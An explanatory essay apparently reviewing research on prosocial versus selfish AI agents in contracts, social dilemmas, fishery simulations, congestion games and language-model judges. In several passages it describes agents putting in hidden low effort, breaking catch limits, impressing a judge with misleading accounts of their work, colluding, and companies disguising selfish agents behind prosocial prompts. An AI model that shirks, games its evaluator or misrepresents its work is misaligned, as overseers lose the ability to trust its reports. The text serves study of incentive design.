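The theorem does not apply if the rules can observe everything relevant, or if they can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and consider such settings unrealistic. But many real cases lie in between. Suppose documentation lowers the chance that the partner misses a deadline from 50% to 20%. The company could charge the writer whenever its partner is late, just as it could charge coders for broken software. Any charge above 3.33 would make documenting worthwhile, even if nobody checked the documentation. The argument for prosocial agents is therefore strongest when bad behaviour leaves no trace that anyone can link to the agent, or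 when the necessary charge is more than the agent can pay.

Economists also disagree about how much incomplete contracts matter. In 1999, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that parties who can predict their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate lose nothing by being unable to describe future events. Critics replied that real parties lack that foresight and commitment. Software might make commitment easier, since a program can carry out a contract automatically, but it doesn't enable the parties to predict their payoffs.

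### Hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested their argument on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. They took prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt stories from GT-HarmBench, showed the models the payoffs, and split each action into a high-effort and a low-effort version. A contract could refer to the action but never to the effort. If mutual cooperation originally paid 12 each and mutual defection paid nothing, two agents that both cooperate now face these payoffs:

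| | B makes high effort | B makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes high effort** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **A makes low effort** | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

The agents played with no contract, a negotiated contract that nobody enforced, or one that a program enforced by fining them, moving payoff between them or overriding their actions. The prompt included an instruction to be selfish, an instruction to be prosocial, or neither. Efficiency here is the percentage of games that reached the single best outcome, in which both agents cooperate with high effort. The table gives averages for the prisoner's dilemma.

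| | Selfish prompt | Default prompt | Prosocial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Unenforced contract | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Contract enforced by code | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

When effort was hidden, selfish agents under enforced contracts cooperated 82% of the time, but efficiency was only 38.9% because they often put in little effort. Prosocial agents reached 99.9% efficiency. In the original games, which had no hidden effort, the difference between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts was only 16 percentage points, which could be due to chance. These results fit the theory's prediction that contracts work well until something important is hidden.

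The efficiency score overstates the loss. If one agent puts in high effort and the other low effort, the game counts as a complete failure, even though they earn 19 together out of a possible 20. Such lopsided outcomes are equilibria once a contract forces both agents to cooperate, because the best reply to low effort is high effort, which earns 7 instead of 6. The theorem measures the loss at the best equilibrium, which is only 1 out of 20 here. The selfish agents did worse than that, earning 63% as much under enforced contracts as prosocial agents earned without contracts.

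These games also require a higher prosocial weight than documentation does. When an agent's partner works hard, high effort lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises welfare by only 1, so the weight λ must be above 2.

### Default agents and their promises

The default agents' results complicate the conclusion that developers must make agents prosocial. Without a contract, these agents reached the best outcome in 9% of games. With an unenforced contract, they reached it in 89%, slightly more often than with an enforced one. A purely self-interested agent has no reason to keep an unenforced promise, let alone to make an effort that the contract couldn't specify. The prompt told agents to honour their commitment, so obedience may explain much of this result, but a written agreement still achieved most of what the prosocial prompt did.

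Huang and colleagues also estimated λ for each model from its choices in the games without contracts, hidden effort or special prompts. They found the λ that best fitted those choices, assuming that a model tends to choose the action with the higher value of own payoff + λ × welfare and makes more mistakes when the values are close. The estimate was 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and zero for GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma and Grok. A negative λ would have fitted GPT-5.4 mini's choices better, which would mean it was willing to accept a lower payoff to make the other player worse off. The estimate was 4.1 for GPT-4o, the only one of the five models that doesn't reason before answering, but its choices were so noisy that the true value could be much higher.

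The λ estimates for four of the models, taken literally, mean that they cared only about themselves, but with an unenforced contract those models reached the best outcome in 59% to 100% of games. The estimated λ therefore describes how a model behaves under one set of conditions and may not be a stable trait. The numerical payoffs in the prompt may also have lowered the estimates, since such payoffs made many models more selfish in tests by Cobben and colleagues.

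The near-perfect scores with the prosocial prompt are less impressive than they look. In a fishery experiment with similar prompts, a selfish agent read that its reward was 10 if it caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, while a prosocial agent read that its reward was 50. The prosocial agent no longer faces a dilemma, because its own reward is highest when the group does best. In the two-player games, it only has to find the largest total in a list of payoffs, and the scores show that models can do this and follow the instruction. They are little evidence of how agents would behave if they gave others a moderate weight, such as 0.5 or 2, because the prompt corresponds to an infinite λ. Training such a weight into a model, as Lu and colleagues did with other utility functions, would test the idea better.

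### Badly drafted contracts

The fishery experiment used the lake from GovSim. In half of the runs, the remaining fish doubled every month, as in the original. In the rest, they multiplied by 1.5 or 2.5 at random. Every month, the agents could discuss a contract and adopt it by majority vote. In the enforced version, GPT-5.4 turned the agreed text into a program that set how much each agent could catch.

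Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tonnes on average. For comparison, a group could sustainably catch at most 600 tonnes a year in the predictable lake. Unenforced contracts raised the total catch by about 30 tonnes. Enforced contracts lowered it by about 28 tonnes in the predictable lake, although they kept the fish alive longer. With selfish agents in that lake, the fish lasted 8.3 months on average with an enforced contract and 6.2 months without one.

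These losses had little to do with anything the rules couldn't express. In the predictable lake, the rule "catch 10 tonnes each when the lake is full" would have been close to ideal, but many groups set limits far below what the lake could sustain. One GPT-4o group limited each agent to 1.5 tonnes until the stock recovered to 75 tonnes, and set no limit above that level. The agents could catch very little while the lake recovered, and could then empty it.

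A group of Grok agents had 70 tonnes of fish left in their lake and agreed to catch exactly 6 tonnes each in the next month, planning to raise this to 10 as the lake recovered. The program that enforced the agreement had no end date, so unless the agents replaced it, it would hold them to 6 tonnes each even when the lake was full. Agents seldom fixed such problems. When a contract was clearly inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12.2% of rounds.

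Prosocial agents made these mistakes too. They wanted the group to do well, but that didn't give them the skill to write a good contract. In one set of five runs with the unpredictable lake, prosocial GPT-4o agents under an enforced contract kept the fish alive every time, but in three runs they caught only about one tonne each at a time.

Selfish agents tried to overfish in 28.2% of rounds under enforced contracts, compared with 38.7% under unenforced ones. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a remaining intention to defect. Self-interest would also explain the attempts if a program merely reduces an excessive catch to the limit, because an agent then loses nothing by asking for more.

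A smaller test kept the wording of a contract fixed and varied whether agents expected it to be enforced. Grok agents had a fishing limit of 3 tonnes each and learned either that the community would enforce it or that it would not. They broke the limit 51% of the time when they expected enforcement and 85% when they didn't. In two-player games with a fixed promise to cooperate, the corresponding rates were 4% and 27%. The belief alone made a large difference, at least for this model. Breaking the limit wasn't necessarily harmful, though, since 3 tonnes is less than a third of what each agent could sustainably catch.

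### Who would deploy a prosocial agent?

A prosocial coder keeps documenting even if its partner never does, in which case it earns 5 and its partner earns 9. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that a single selfish agent can make a shared resource collapse.

The problem also affects which agents companies choose to deploy. Suppose two companies each send an agent to the shared codebase, and each company receives its agent's payoff. If the other company sends a prosocial agent, a company gets 9 by sending a selfish one and 8 by sending a prosocial one. If the other company sends a selfish agent, those payoffs fall to 6 and 5. Each company therefore does better by sending a selfish agent, whatever the other does. The companies now face the prisoner's dilemma themselves, and solving it may require a rule about which agents they can deploy.

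Such a rule would need a way to check an agent's prosocial weight. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's source code before working together. An inspection would have to confirm that an agent is running the code it shows, since a company could otherwise show a prosocial prompt and use a selfish one.

*Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (2011) finds that one altruistic player sending traffic through a shared network can greatly increase its own payoff, but only if the other players believe it is altruistic and change their routes accordingly. Being seen as altruistic wouldn't help the coder in a single round, because its partner saves 1 by skipping the documentation whatever it believes about the coder.

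A designer also has to decide whose welfare the agent should value. Sellers that valued only one another's profit would keep prices high at the buyers' expense. They would avoid this if they also valued the buyers' welfare, but the designer would again have to list everyone who matters and might leave someone out.

### When altruism makes congestion worse

Prosocial agents can also reach worse outcomes than selfish ones without anyone exploiting them. Suppose two agents both use an old data format and earn 3 each. If only one switches to a new format, it earns 4 but breaks its partner's work, so the partner earns 0. If both switch, they earn 5 each. Two selfish agents both switch, because each earns more by switching, whatever the other does. But starting from the old format, an agent with λ above 0.5 won't switch first, because it would gain 1 and reduce total welfare by 2. Two such agents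 can stay at 3 each, although a message suggesting that they switch together might be enough to change this.

Researchers have measured this effect in congestion games, where players choose among shared resources, such as roads or servers, that get slower as more players use them. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, give each player the objective of minimising

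(1 − α) × own cost + α × total cost

This is the same kind of preference as before, with λ = α/(1 − α), where α is 0 for selfish players and 1 for fully altruistic ones. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Caragiannis and colleagues that, in games where delays grow in proportion to use, the total cost in the worst equilibrium can be as much as (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) times the lowest possible cost. This ratio rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for fully altruistic ones. For the best equilibrium, Chen and colleagues derive an upper limit of 2/(1 + α), which falls from 2 to 1. Full altruism therefore makes the ideal outcome stable, but it can also make some very bad outcomes stable. Altruism does not have this drawback in a simpler kind of game, where each player picks one of several resources open to everyone and all players are equally altruistic.

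A mixture of altruistic and selfish agents has a further problem. Suppose 100 agents each have one job to run, and half are altruistic.

| Server | Who can use it | Time per job |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Everyone | 0.2 minutes × the number of jobs on it |
| Slow | Only the altruists | 20 minutes |
| Private | Only the selfish agents | 10 minutes |

If all 100 agents were selfish, 50 could use the fast server and 50 the private one, and every job would take 10 minutes. With altruists, another stable outcome is that the selfish agents fill the fast server while the altruists use the slow one. An altruist that joined the fast server would wait about 10 minutes and delay 50 other jobs by 0.2 minutes each, adding up to just over 20 minutes, so it stays on the slow server. The average job then takes 15 minutes. The selfish agents are no better off, since they already had a server that took 10 minutes.

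The average time here is 1.5 times what it would be if everyone were selfish. This is the worst possible ratio in the type of network studied by Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, when delays grow in proportion to use. The potential harm is greatest when half of the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears when all of it is. With 10% altruists, the worst ratio is 1.1. These are worst cases, and typical networks may do much better.

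Huang and colleagues point out that congestion games are not social dilemmas, because no action is always the cooperative one. These results therefore don't contradict their theorems. But the results limit the practical advice, since software agents often choose between shared servers, and different developers are unlikely to make all their agents prosocial at the same time.

### Letting a language model judge

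A designer can also try to shrink the gap by using rules that can recognise more. A language model might be able to tell useful documentation from padding, which a fixed program can't do. In *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (2024), Nicolas Della Penna proposes mechanisms in which agents write reports in ordinary language instead of submitting the bids or rankings that a traditional mechanism accepts. A language model reads the reports, chooses the outcome and sets the payments. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if the model understands the world well enough and the agents' information overlaps enough that the other reports largely reveal what any one agent knows.

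Such a judge could read the coders' accounts of their work and pay 1.50 for good documentation, enough to cover the cost of writing it. But an agent would then gain from anything that impressed the judge, including a confident account of documentation that helps nobody. This is the same problem as disguised quick work, except that the agent uses its written account as the disguise.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes that an agent's report may influence what a company decides but must not influence how the company scores that agent, since the score determines the agent's pay. For example, if several agents compete to move a company's software to a new system, the company can use all their proposals to choose the winner, then pay the winner according to hidden tests, activity logs and later audits. For documentation, the company could give another agent the code and its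 documentation, without the writer's description of them, and pay the writer if that agent completes a task.

Using two prompts for the same model would not necessarily achieve this separation. If the second prompt contains a summary based on the agent's report, the report can still influence the score. Language models also tend to favour text they wrote, so a judge may be biased towards copies of itself.

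#### How much influence is too much?

Della Penna derives a condition under which honest reporting is an agent's best choice:

γ > D + 2Lε

- γ is how much more an honest report earns than a dishonest one when the agent can't influence its score.
- D is the most that an agent could gain outside the payment by swaying the decision, for example by winning a contract.
- L is the difference between the largest and smallest possible payments.
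- ε is how far the actual judgement can depart from one that the agent can't influence, measured as a difference in probabilities.

The 2 is there because the judge can be wrong in two ways, by scoring an honest report too low and a dishonest one too high.

Larger payments can outweigh an agent's interest in the decision, but they can't make up for a judge that is too easy to influence. Suppose payments range from 0 to 10, honesty earns 3 more under an independent judgement, and swaying the decision is worth 1. The condition is then 3 > 1 + 20ε, so ε must be below 0.1. If ε is 0.12, the company can fix the problem by doubling all payments, because 6 is greater than 1 + 40 × 0.12 = 5.8. If ε is 0.2, no increase is enough, because at the original payments the judge's errors could be worth 4 to a dishonest agent while honesty is worth only 3, and both amounts grow in proportion to the payments.

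Random audits can help in that case. If the company uses the independent judgement with probability p and the ordinary judge otherwise, the effective ε falls to (1 − p) × 0.2, so the condition holds if the company audits more than half the time. Agents must not be able to predict or influence which reports it will audit, or they would cheat only in the others.

Testing can show that a report influences its author's score, but not that the influence is below a given limit. Della Penna therefore recommends limiting the influence by design, for instance by adding random noise so that changing one report can only slightly change the chance of any score. The noise also makes payments less informative, which reduces the reward for honesty.

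#### Paying agents for agreement

Separating agents' payments from the company's decision can matter even when nobody is deceiving the judge. Suppose eleven agents report on the same fact, each is right 80% of the time, and the company follows the majority. If payments range from 0 to 1 and depend on the company's decision, an honest agent can expect to earn at most 0.03 more than one that deliberately reports the opposite of what it observed, because a single report rarely changes the majority. If the company instead pays each agent for agreeing with the majority of the other ten, the honest agent can expect to earn about 0.58 more.

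That calculation assumes the agents err independently. Copies of one model often make the same mistake, and the company would then pay them all for agreeing on a wrong answer. Agents could also arrange in advance what to report. Della Penna lists collusion and duplicate agents among the problems that separation does not solve. He suggests experiments, such as gradually showing a judge more of an agent's report and measuring how much the reward for honesty shrinks, but reports no results.
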